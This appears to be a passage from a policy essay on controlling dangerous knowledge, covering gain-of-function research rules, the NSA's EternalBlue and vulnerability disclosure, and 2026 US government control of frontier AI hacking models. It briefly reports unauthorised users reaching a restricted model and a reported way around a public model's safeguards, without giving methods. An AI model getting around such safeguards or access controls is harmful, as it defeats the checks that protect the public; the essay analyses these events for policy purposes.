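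A Dutch court upheld the requirement in September 2013. An appeal court annulled that ruling in July 2015, but only on procedural grounds. Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015) therefore asks whether the debate is back where it started.

Export law allowed the Dutch government to forbid publication, a power the American board lacked. But the power came late, after *Science* and the board had already read an earlier version of the paper. It also covered only one laboratory, so if the minister had refused permission, Kawaoka's paper would still have appeared in *Nature* the following week.

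### The risk of an accident

A virus can escape from a laboratory by accident. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) tried to estimate this risk for flu viruses altered to spread between people. They supported most research on dangerous germs, which they thought posed little or no risk of a global outbreak, and objected only to making new pandemic viruses.

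They started from American records, which showed four infections among staff in about 2,044 laboratory-years of work on select agents at biosafety level 3, or roughly a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection per laboratory per year. They put the chance that one infected worker would start a widespread outbreak at between 5 and 60 per cent. Multiplying the two gives a 0.01 to 0.1 per cent chance of a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work. They then assumed that the virus would infect between a quarter and somewhat over a third of the world's population and kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected.

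*Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) gives a corrected estimate of 20 million to 1.6 billion deaths if a pandemic happened. Weighted by the small chance of a pandemic, that is 2,000 to 1.6 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. The top figure is probably too high, because it assumes that a virus adapted to spread among people would kill as large a share of the people it infected as H5N1 kills among its known cases, and doctors often miss mild cases of H5N1.

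Fouchier objected that none of the recorded infections involved a virus and that his laboratory took many extra precautions. He put the chance of an infection there at one in ten million per worker per year, or one in a million for his staff of ten. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time for Escape*, compares the one-in-a-million figure with the rate of 0.2 per cent from federal data, which is 2,000 times higher.

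Fouchier had a point about viruses, but his estimate is hard to believe. No laboratory has operated for long enough to show that it would have only one infection in a million years, so the estimate depends on his having thought of everything that could go wrong. Even if all 2,044 laboratory-years had involved viruses, a record of no infections would rule out only infection rates above about 0.15 per cent a year.

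The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2019) counted at least fourteen organisations that had created bird flu viruses able to spread through the air. If each ran one such laboratory for ten years, Lipsitch and Inglesby's range would imply a 1.4 to 13 per cent chance of at least one pandemic. Fouchier's rate of infection, with the same assumptions about how the virus would spread, would imply a chance below 0.01 per cent.

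The risk of an accident does not depend on whether the laboratory belongs to a university or a government, or on whether it publishes. The anthrax at Sverdlovsk escaped from a highly secret Soviet government plant. Concentrated control reduces accidents only if it leads fewer laboratories to do the work or makes them more careful.

### American rules from 2014 to 2024

In 2014 the CDC reported that laboratories had received live anthrax instead of dead samples, and that deadly H5N1 had contaminated a milder flu virus. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) found forgotten vials of smallpox. None of these incidents involved making new viruses, but on 17 October the government stopped funding experiments likely to make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Such work is often called "gain-of-function" research, though the term properly covers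 any experiment, including harmless ones, that gives an organism a new trait.

Rules issued in January 2017 let departments resume funding once they had set up their own reviews, and the health department did so that December. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, thinks the most important condition was the one he calls "No Blue Sky", which barred scientists from creating a pathogen unless it could credibly cause a future pandemic even without their work. Without that condition, they could spend years preparing for a disease that would threaten people only if it escaped from their own laboratory.

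The health department reviewed only four proposals in seven years. It approved two with changes, paid for only the safer parts of another and rejected the last. Yet in a survey of biosafety staff, 63 of 361 said that their institutions did research that might create such pathogens. Either many of them misunderstood the definition or the review missed most of the work, and Epstein finds neither explanation reassuring.

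The government replaced these rules in May 2024. Epstein criticises the new policy for dropping "No Blue Sky", though it still required the benefits to justify the risks. Like the earlier rules, it applied only to government-funded research. Controlling privately funded research would require new regulations or a new law.

### The 2025 order and the 2026 ban

President Trump signed an order on 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. It suspended federal funding for the most dangerous experiments and called for stricter rules within 120 days, but they took more than a year. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July and published on 28 July, goes further than its predecessors because it bans federal funding for a whole class of research. The ban covers work that could seriously harm society, such as making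 a germ deadlier or easier to spread, defeating a vaccine, or bringing back an extinct disease. It also covers research in "countries of concern".

If a project might fall into the banned class, a new review body must confirm that it does not. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up this body and institutions 180 days to set up their own committees. The 2025 suspension stays in force until the new system is working. Scientists must certify their own proposals, but the review body may audit up to a quarter of those certified as raising no concern. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding for up to five years. The policy only encourages institutions that take no federal money to follow the rules.

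In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who writes for the campaign group Biosafety Now, interprets the ban as covering experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. That seems right, although a footnote requires reviewers to weigh possible medical benefits. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's categories are broad and that stopping research in them would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The old rules caught four projects in seven years, so the government had reason to widen them. Whether it has gone too far depends on how reviewers interpret "significant negative societal consequences", which the policy defines loosely.

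A ban of this kind is meant to stop people from creating the knowledge, which avoids the problem of deciding who may see it. But it binds only those who want American funding, and other governments can pay for the same experiments. The policy also barely addresses results scientists already have. It suggests that journals consider stricter review, but it doesn't create the system the board lacked in 2012 for passing withheld details to vetted researchers.

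### Data for training AI models

The 2026 policy does not ban research done purely on computers, even research that designs new biological agents, unless a country, institution or person of concern is involved. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the White House will instead convene a group to monitor AI in biology. A scientist with a federal grant could therefore design a dangerous virus with an AI model, but could not use federal money to make it.

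Some scientists want to control what such models learn from. In February 2026, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) argued for limiting access to a narrow band of new data about pathogens. More than 100 researchers had endorsed the general idea. The proposal sorts data into five levels by how much they would help a model acquire dangerous abilities, with stricter controls at each level. Most biological data would stay open. The paper compares these controls to the rules that let researchers study medical records while protecting patients. Jassi Pannu, a co-author, told reporters that legitimate researchers should have access but that nobody should be "posting it anonymously on the internet", according to Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026). Some developers already leave data on viruses out of training, but if the data are public, anyone can add them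 to an open model later.

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) doubts that narrow limits can work. It argues that nobody can identify in advance which data points to remove so that a model can't learn to make viruses more harmful but can still make useful predictions, such as whether a vaccine is safe. The main option would be to exclude large amounts of data. This is a serious objection to removing individual items from a training set, but a weaker one to controlling whole categories of new experimental results, which is closer to what Bloomfield and colleagues propose. It still suggests that the band of controlled data may not stay narrow.

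Others would control the tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a January 2026 plan to base access to biological AI models on each model's risk. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet users who want advanced capabilities in their general models. These schemes resemble the limited sharing that the board wanted in 2012. They are easier to run because a company can watch how a customer uses a model and cut off access, which nobody can do with a paper once it has been sent out.

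In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were among those who asked lawmakers to require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders and keep records. Screening is a way to control a material, as governments have done with uranium, so it can still help after a method becomes public.

Any limit on data also needs an exception for outbreaks. In January 2020, vaccine makers began work within days after Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus. Data on a dangerous virus that is already spreading would be among the first to be restricted, and a committee that took a month to approve access would have delayed the vaccines by a month.

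## Software flaws kept secret by the National Security Agency

A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw for which the maker has not yet released a fix. An intelligence agency that finds one can tell the maker, which protects everyone who installs the fix, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into computers. Keeping it secret leaves the agency's own country exposed, because hospitals, companies and soldiers at home usually run the same software as the people the agency spies on. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has reasons for either choice, because it spies on foreign computers and helps protect the American government's.

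### EternalBlue

The NSA built a hacking tool called EternalBlue to exploit a flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for more than five years, according to former employees quoted in *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. One of them called the intelligence it produced "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". In the early years it often crashed the computers it attacked, so a senior supervisor had to approve each target. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. One former employee said that if a target had noticed the tool and turned it against the United States, the entire Defense Department would have been vulnerable.

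In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools. When the agency learned that somebody had stolen the tool EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft, which released a fix in March 2017. In April the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue as a finished tool, not just a description of the flaw. The NSA's programmers had already done the skilled work, so even a novice could use it without the kind of tacit knowledge needed to build a bomb from a stolen design.

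Nobody outside the Shadow Brokers has established how the group got the tools. In 2016 the FBI arrested an NSA contractor, Harold Martin, for taking home a huge quantity of secret material, which allegedly included almost the whole library of hacking tools. He went to prison for keeping the material, but prosecutors never accused him of giving it to anyone. An agency can also lose a tool by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group widely linked to China had used versions of some NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought this group might have detected an NSA attack and copied the tools from it.

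### WannaCry and NotPetya

On 12 May 2017, a program called WannaCry began spreading using EternalBlue. It scrambled the files on each computer it reached and demanded a ransom to restore them. It infected more than 300,000 computers, according to SC Magazine. The attack disrupted British hospitals, the Russian interior ministry and Brazilian tax offices. The British health department later estimated that it had cost the National Health Service £92 million. A British security researcher with no government role limited the damage by finding a way to switch WannaCry off within hours. By the end of the year, the American and British governments had publicly blamed North Korea.

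NotPetya followed on 27 June. It looked like ransomware but was built to destroy data. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping line Maersk and the drug company Merck. Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time, later confirmed an official estimate of more than $10 billion in damage. In February 2018 the United States and Britain blamed the Russian military. The United States responded mainly with sanctions and, in 2020, criminal charges against six Russian military intelligence officers, whom Russia was unlikely to hand over.

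If these attributions are right, a leak from one government supplied two others with a weapon. The NSA had the same weapon, but this did not deter either of them. The fix protected people, and the NSA could have helped Microsoft write it at any time in the previous five years. To write it, Microsoft needed to know about the flaw but did not need a tool for exploiting it.

It is harder to say how much of the damage earlier disclosure would have prevented. The Conversation argues that users would have had much more time to update if the NSA had told Microsoft five years earlier. But the fix had been available for two months when WannaCry struck and for more than three when NotPetya did, and many people had not installed it. NotPetya could also spread using passwords it found on infected computers, so it would have done serious harm even without EternalBlue. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon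 cybersecurity official, thought that the disclosure process had worked but that no senior official had told the public how urgent the fix was.

However, the outcome depended on luck. The NSA learned of the theft in time to warn Microsoft, and the American military had already replaced much of its most vulnerable software. If the Shadow Brokers had published EternalBlue in 2014, neither protection would have been in place. Blake Darché, a former NSA analyst quoted by CyberScoop, expected spies and criminals to keep using it for years.

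### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The American government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw ("equities" are the interests of different agencies). A version of the process has existed since 2010, and the Obama administration strengthened it in 2014. If the NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years, it probably found the flaw after the process began. But Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* points out that outsiders do not know whether every flaw went through the process or whether officials reconsidered the flaws they had kept secret.

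On 15 November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published the charter that governs the process. According to FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017), it revealed which agencies take part and what they must consider. Sauter (2017), in *Document*, reproduced the White House statement that accompanied it. Ten bodies sit on the review board:

- the departments of Defense, Justice, Homeland Security, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce
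- the CIA
- the Office of Management and Budget
- the Office of the Director of National Intelligence

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department and also runs the board's secretariat. If members cannot agree, they vote.

The board is supposed to weigh how widely people use the software, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, how much harm an attacker could do with it, and whether people would install a fix. It weighs these factors against the flaw's value for spying, police work or military operations, and considers whether the government has another way to get the same result. It also considers the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review that decision every year. The charter has a large exception for flaws covered by agreements with foreign governments or private suppliers, so an agency can buy a flaw on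 terms that keep it away from the board.

Most of the board's members have no hacking operations of their own to protect, so the NSA is not simply judging itself. Control is still concentrated, though, because nobody on the board is accountable to foreign hospitals, which had as much at stake in EternalBlue as American ones.

Outsiders can check very little of the board's work. Keith Alexander, who directed the NSA until 2014, said that the agency reported about 90 per cent of the flaws it found. That figure does not show how many flaws the agency did not report or how dangerous they were, and an agency would want to keep the most powerful ones. In a report made public in early 2025, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence said that the government had disclosed 39 flaws to software makers or the public in 2023, including ten that it had considered but not disclosed in earlier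 years. The report did not give the number of flaws that the government kept secret. Hardly anything about the board's decisions in 2025 and 2026 is public.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

The case for keeping a flaw secret is strongest if nobody else is likely to find it. But sometimes different people find the same flaw at almost the same time. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in software that protects web traffic, went unnoticed for years until researchers at Google and a Finnish company found it independently within days of each other in 2014.

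Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, tried to measure how often this happens. Their study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, used information about 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw) from a private group they call BUSBY. The exploits dated from 2002 to 2016, and Ablon and Bogart think the collection resembles what a sophisticated government might hold. For the 127 exploits with usable dates, they estimated that the underlying flaws stayed secret for an average of 6.9 years after BUSBY found them. A quarter became public within about a year and a half, and another quarter stayed secret for more than nine and a half years. Outsiders found and disclosed 5.76 per cent of the collection in a typical year, and under 1 per cent in a typical 90-day period.

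*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates of rediscovery, which it defined as two different parties reporting the same flaw. It examined 2,679 mostly serious flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone operating system, and OpenSSL, the software that contained the Heartbleed flaw. Overall, 12.7 per cent of the flaws had been rediscovered. The rate was 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for Android. OpenSSL's rate was only 3.5 per cent, but its records are poor and do not even list Heartbleed as a rediscovery.

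These figures come from a revised version of the paper. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (July 2017) admitted that they had counted some Chrome reports as rediscoveries when both reports came from the same person or from Google's own testing system. They also withdrew an estimate of how many of the NSA's secret flaws other people would find, because nobody outside the government knows what kind of flaws the agency keeps. When the original paper appeared, Herr had told CyberScoop that such a high rediscovery rate meant the government should keep fewer flaws or examine them more closely. The revised paper still calls for stricter standards but makes no strong claim about the government's stock of flaws.

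The two studies differ mainly because they looked at different flaws. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws that they could turn into working attacks, and may have looked in places or used methods that public researchers did not. The other study looked at flaws that somebody had reported to the maker, which were probably easier to find. The studies also counted different events. Ablon and Bogart measured how often BUSBY's secret flaws became public. Herr and colleagues counted any second report, including one from the company's own staff, but only until the maker released a fix, after which people have little reason to report the flaw again. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

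The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because RAND's two figures are hard to reconcile. If outsiders found 5.76 per cent of the flaws every year, the average flaw would stay secret for about 17 years. An average of 6.9 years implies a yearly rate of about 13.5 per cent, which is close to Herr and colleagues' overall figure. The mismatch arises partly because the 6.9-year estimate leaves out flaws whose status was uncertain and flaws in abandoned software that nobody will ever fix, and partly because 5.76 per cent is the median of yearly rates that varied a good deal. An official who cites 5.76 per cent as the chance that outsiders will find a particular flaw in the next year is therefore probably too optimistic.

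Some people in the business think secret flaws last for much less time. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Logan Brown, whose company sells them, says that in his experience the average is closer to one year and the maximum is three. His figures may be lower because his customers want flaws in popular programs, which many other people are also searching. The Shadow Brokers' leak provides a little evidence about the NSA itself. Someone else had already found and used one of the five serious flaws in the leak, a rate of 20 per cent. Herr and colleagues warn that five flaws may not represent the agency's whole stock.

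An intelligence agency needs to know how often a hostile government finds the same flaw and keeps quiet about it, and none of this measures that exactly. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes this point about the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart think two secret groups could find the same flaw more often than the rate they measured, because both may use similar methods to look for similar flaws. The rate could also be lower, because a group that already has a few good flaws in a program has little reason to look for more.

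### When keeping a flaw is worth the risk

The rediscovery rate matters more the longer an agency keeps a flaw. If the chance of someone else finding it is 5.76 per cent each year, the chance over five years is about 26 per cent. At 12.7 per cent a year it is 49 per cent, and at 21.9 per cent it is 71 per cent. These figures are rough because most rediscoveries may come early.

Suppose a flaw could cause $10 billion of damage in the wrong hands, as NotPetya did, and one in ten of the people who might find it is hostile. Keeping it secret for another year then has an expected cost of about $58 million at RAND's yearly rate, or about $219 million at the Android rate. The agency should disclose the flaw if a year of intelligence from it is worth less than the expected cost. That cost would be lower if much of the damage would happen even after disclosure because people do not install fixes,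 and most flaws could never do $10 billion of damage.

But an agency can lose a flaw in ways other than rediscovery, as the NSA did with EternalBlue. If there were a 2 per cent chance each year that a hostile group would steal the tool, that alone would add $200 million to the expected cost in this example, over three times the cost of rediscovery at RAND's rate. A theft can also expose many flaws at once. An agency with a hundred such flaws might expect other researchers to find a few each year, but a single thief could take all the rest. The RAND study was reassuring about rediscovery but did not measure the risk of theft.

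The argument for disclosure also depends on whether fixing one flaw makes people safer. Ablon and Bogart note that others may rarely find a given flaw because the software contains so many. If so, an attacker can soon replace a flaw that has been fixed, and disclosure achieves little. This seems right for ordinary flaws, but few flaws could have replaced EternalBlue, which let an attack spread by itself through a huge number of computers.

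Both studies used data from before AI models became good at finding flaws. Their rediscovery rates are probably too low now that models such as GPT-6 Cyber are in use, because more people can search for flaws and people who use the same model are likely to find the same ones. Herr and colleagues made a similar point about the automated testing tools of 2017, which were available to attackers as well as defenders. If the yearly chance of rediscovery rose to 50 per cent, a flaw would have about a 3 per cent chance of staying secret for five years.

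AI also makes disclosed flaws easier for the agency to replace, which is another reason to disclose them. The effect on public safety is less certain because, in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, disclosure does the most good when defenders are close to fixing nearly all of a program's flaws.

### The value for intelligence

Once the NSA discloses a flaw and people install the fix, nobody can use that flaw against them, including any rival who had secretly found it. Richard Ledgett, a former deputy director of the agency, said that disclosing every flaw would be "unilateral disarmament", but the comparison is misleading because dismantling a missile leaves rivals' missiles in place. If rivals rarely find the same flaws, disclosure seldom takes anything away from them, but then the agency cannot also claim that it has to keep a flaw because its rivals have it.

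A better defence is that hacking reveals who carried out an attack or who is planning one. The American government's confidence in blaming North Korea and Russia probably rested partly on secret access to foreign computers. A careful hostile group will install every available fix, so an agency may need an unknown flaw to get into its computers. Ablon and Bogart accept that such cases may exist, but they observe that most attacks use known flaws and that many others trick someone with an email. An agency that kept fewer secret flaws would therefore lose some of its access but keep much of it.

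The public cannot judge how much intelligence is at stake. The praise for EternalBlue came from anonymous former employees, and the government has not named an attack that the tool helped to stop. An official quoted by FCW said that the government had given up "some really exquisite capabilities" by disclosing flaws, but the public cannot check that claim either. The NSA may well have had good reasons to use EternalBlue for a few months or even a year. Keeping it for five years is much harder to defend, because the agency's staff knew how much damage it could do and the agency could not protect its tools from theft.

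Samir Jain, a former White House cyber official, said that flaws in widely used software can be the most valuable for spying because they give access to more targets. The same flaws would also do the most harm if an attacker exploited them. An agency that ranks flaws by their usefulness for spying will therefore tend to keep secret the ones the public most needs fixed, unless people outside the agency can overrule it.

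## United States control of access to frontier AI models in 2026

The NSA used EternalBlue for more than five years before Microsoft could fix the flaw it exploited. In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of previously unknown software flaws within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public, but let selected organisations use it to find and repair flaws under an arrangement called Project Glasswing.

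At that point a company was deciding who could use the capability. By the end of June, the US government had set up a process for seeing such models early, forced Anthropic to withdraw two of them, and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third model.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists launch partners including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. These partners and a further group of organisations that maintain important software made up about 50 initial members. On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 more (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026), based in over 15 countries and including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people.

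Glasswing works much like a counter-coalition that relies on deterrence by denial, although its members don't have their own copies of the model. They use it on computers run by Anthropic or a cloud company, so Anthropic can end their access.

The members found flaws much faster than anyone could fix them. By 22 May, they and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they considered high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Anthropic model in an earlier version.

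Progress was slower in open-source software, which anyone can read and reuse and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. The Next Web wrongly applied this 14 per cent patch rate to all 10,000 flaws. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

Anthropic also publishes counts of flaws of every severity in open-source software. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) gives the figures for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November.

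| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of flaws patched doubled, but the number waiting for a patch tripled. Some of the flaws still waiting will turn out to be harmless or mistaken, because Anthropic sent many reports at maintainers' request without an independent check. Anthropic may also miss fixes that maintainers release without announcing them. But a released patch protects only the people who install it.

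These are a company's figures for its own product, and outsiders have questioned them. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws and complains that Anthropic would not release the details. Garrity (2026), writing for VulnCheck, a firm that sells information about software flaws, checked Anthropic's public ledger in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Anthropic claimed 421 patched flaws on its dashboard at the time, but the ledger listed only 202. Of the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent high or critical, while the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3 per cent.

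The outside firms that Anthropic hired were more favourable, and by November they had judged 94 per cent of the 6,376 findings they reviewed to be real. Most of the flaws therefore probably exist, but many are probably less serious than the model rated them.

### Unauthorised users and White House resistance

A few outsiders gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Arab News' *Anthropic's Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) says they belonged to a private online forum and had used the model regularly since then, though not for hacking. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group reportedly still had access two weeks later. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Investigates Uninvited Access to Mythos AI Model* reports that Anthropic said it had found no sign that the activity went beyond its suppliers'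 systems.

No known harm followed, but the case shows how an insider at a supplier can get around careful vetting of the main members. Adding members makes such leaks more likely. If each organisation had a hypothetical, independent 1 per cent chance a year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 40 per cent a year with 50 members and 87 per cent with 200. Anthropic can end this kind of leak once it notices, so the damage depends on how quickly it notices. It could not cut off someone who had stolen the model's weights.

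At the end of April, the White House raised a similar objection to Anthropic's plan to admit more companies, which would have brought the total to about 120. It cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic told Axios that computing power was not a constraint and that it was discussing new members with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). About five weeks later, Anthropic announced an expansion larger than the one the White House had opposed. The government may have delayed some repairs by resisting, but Anthropic might have needed part of that time to vet the new members anyway.

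### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June, the day of the expansion. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of how well AI models can hack. They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model has crossed it, after consulting other officials.

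The order then describes what a developer with such a model may choose to do:

1. Ask the government whether a model still in development is covered.
2. Give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners.
3. Work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get the model early.

The order states that none of this authorises a mandatory system of licensing or advance approval. Just Security argues that the president would have needed existing statutory authority or a new law from Congress to create one. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that an early draft would have made the review mandatory, and that a later one allowed 90 days. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, welcomed the shorter 30-day period because companies could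 run the review alongside their other preparations and avoid delaying a release. Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* (2026) reports that he also said the process would cover only big advances in hacking ability.

The government has a good reason to want to examine models early, because a company can measure what its model does to test software but cannot see classified networks or much of what foreign spies are attempting. OpenAI's Chris Lehane made this argument for the order, according to IBM's *White House order creates classified benchmark for advanced AI models*. The order also created a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury with the NSA and the federal cyber defence agency CISA, to check reported flaws, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. If it works, it could ease the shortage of people that has held Glasswing back.

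But early access also lets the NSA use a model that is very good at finding software flaws for up to a month before the companies that make the software can. The agency could use that time to secure government computers or to collect flaws for spying. The order does not specify which, or require the NSA to disclose the flaws it finds, so those decisions presumably fall to the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The order does call for protection against insiders during the government's access, which is sensible because the NSA has lost many of its hacking tools.

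### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, a new model for vetted users, but with safeguards meant to block hacking and dangerous biology. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes how quickly the company changed its mind about whether such a release could be safe. As recently as 2 June, Anthropic had written that it had not yet built strong enough safeguards and that, to its knowledge, no other developer had either.

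On the evening of Friday 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The department relied on export controls, which restrict what companies may send abroad or share with foreigners. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it shut off both models for everyone.

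The department's letter did not explain its security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the demonstration it had reviewed showed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that nearly all new releases would halt if the government applied this standard to every company. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a fair and open process set out in law.

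Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the government has not published its evidence, so outsiders cannot tell how serious it was. A quick suspension during an investigation would have been reasonable if the method had given strangers most of what Mythos could do. But if Anthropic's account is right, the suspension did little to stop attackers, who could have used another model, and it took a useful tool away from defenders. Glasswing's members could presumably keep using Mythos Preview, which the order did not cover.

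In the last week of June the government let over 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists the promises that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had made in return:

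- to look for security risks and deal with them
- to work with the government on procedures for Mythos, Fable and future models
- to report malicious activity to the government

Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed. Anthropic also said it would give officials its most advanced models to test before release. It planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating weaknesses in a model's safeguards by how serious they are. The company and the government had no such scale on 12 June, when they disagreed about how serious a weakness was.

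The administration said that it feared misuse by military and intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other countries. On the day it lifted the controls, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, compared the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. The comparison fits defence poorly, because a country can use a model to help repair its own weak points but cannot use a nuclear weapon that way. It also did little to reassure allies. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power to shut off a model a "kill switch" and said that Europe needed its own AI. If other governments respond by developing their own, the American controls will have led to more countries with advanced models.

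### GPT-5.6 and a framework nobody can read

While Anthropic was negotiating, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 to the public. On 26 June it offered the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it had shared with the government, and said the government had requested this limit. OpenAI did not want the arrangement to become the "long-term default", according to RANE (2026), a risk advisory firm. By 8 July the administration had approved a broad release.

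OpenAI's delay was short and no law required it, but the government had just forced a competitor's best models off the market. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that the export controls acted as a threat to every other developer, so the system is "voluntary" in name only. An essay from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, *What Should Be Done* (2026), had reached the same conclusion in June.

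The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and then declined to publish it. *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026) reports that the framework does not restrict open models after their release, one of its few known provisions. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said on 13 October that the framework was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who had seen it, or whether it allowed companies to share models with foreign governments. The last question is important to Glasswing, whose members work in many countries and may want their own governments to test the tools they depend on.

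Companies kept releasing powerful models under these arrangements. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that Fable 5.1 was on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners. On 6 October Anthropic opened a three-level access programme that security teams could apply to, and moved Glasswing's members into it. It has since put *Claude Fable 5.2* on general sale at a lower price. So far the government's system has delayed models by weeks but has not permanently kept any named model from the public.

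### Secrecy and political use

The government has a practical reason to keep its hacking test secret, because foreign agencies could use a published version to work out which attacks it knows how to detect. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) acknowledges this but objects that the order does not require even an unclassified summary for Congress or give federal auditors a role. Neither the public nor security staff at most of the companies that run essential services can tell whether officials apply the threshold consistently, although those staff have to defend against the models in question.

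Hickok also objects to letting an intelligence agency help decide which organisations get the strongest models first. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British think tank RUSI, describes the decision about who may use these models as moving from open politics into national security. A government that keeps the test secret could still publish the rules for choosing partners, the number of models reviewed and the reasons for any refusal without helping an attacker.

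Critics worry about political use because the government was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in the year, the company had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The Pentagon then labelled it a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. The label is usually reserved for foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued, and the case was unresolved when Trump signed the order in June. In April, while other parts of the government were testing Mythos, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, told Congress that an "ideological lunatic" ran the company.

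Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that the administration could use the joint choice of partners against companies it is in conflict with. The Center for American Progress imagines officials giving one political party early access to a new model before an election while denying it to the other. It offers no evidence that anything like this has happened and concedes that the export controls may have been legitimate.

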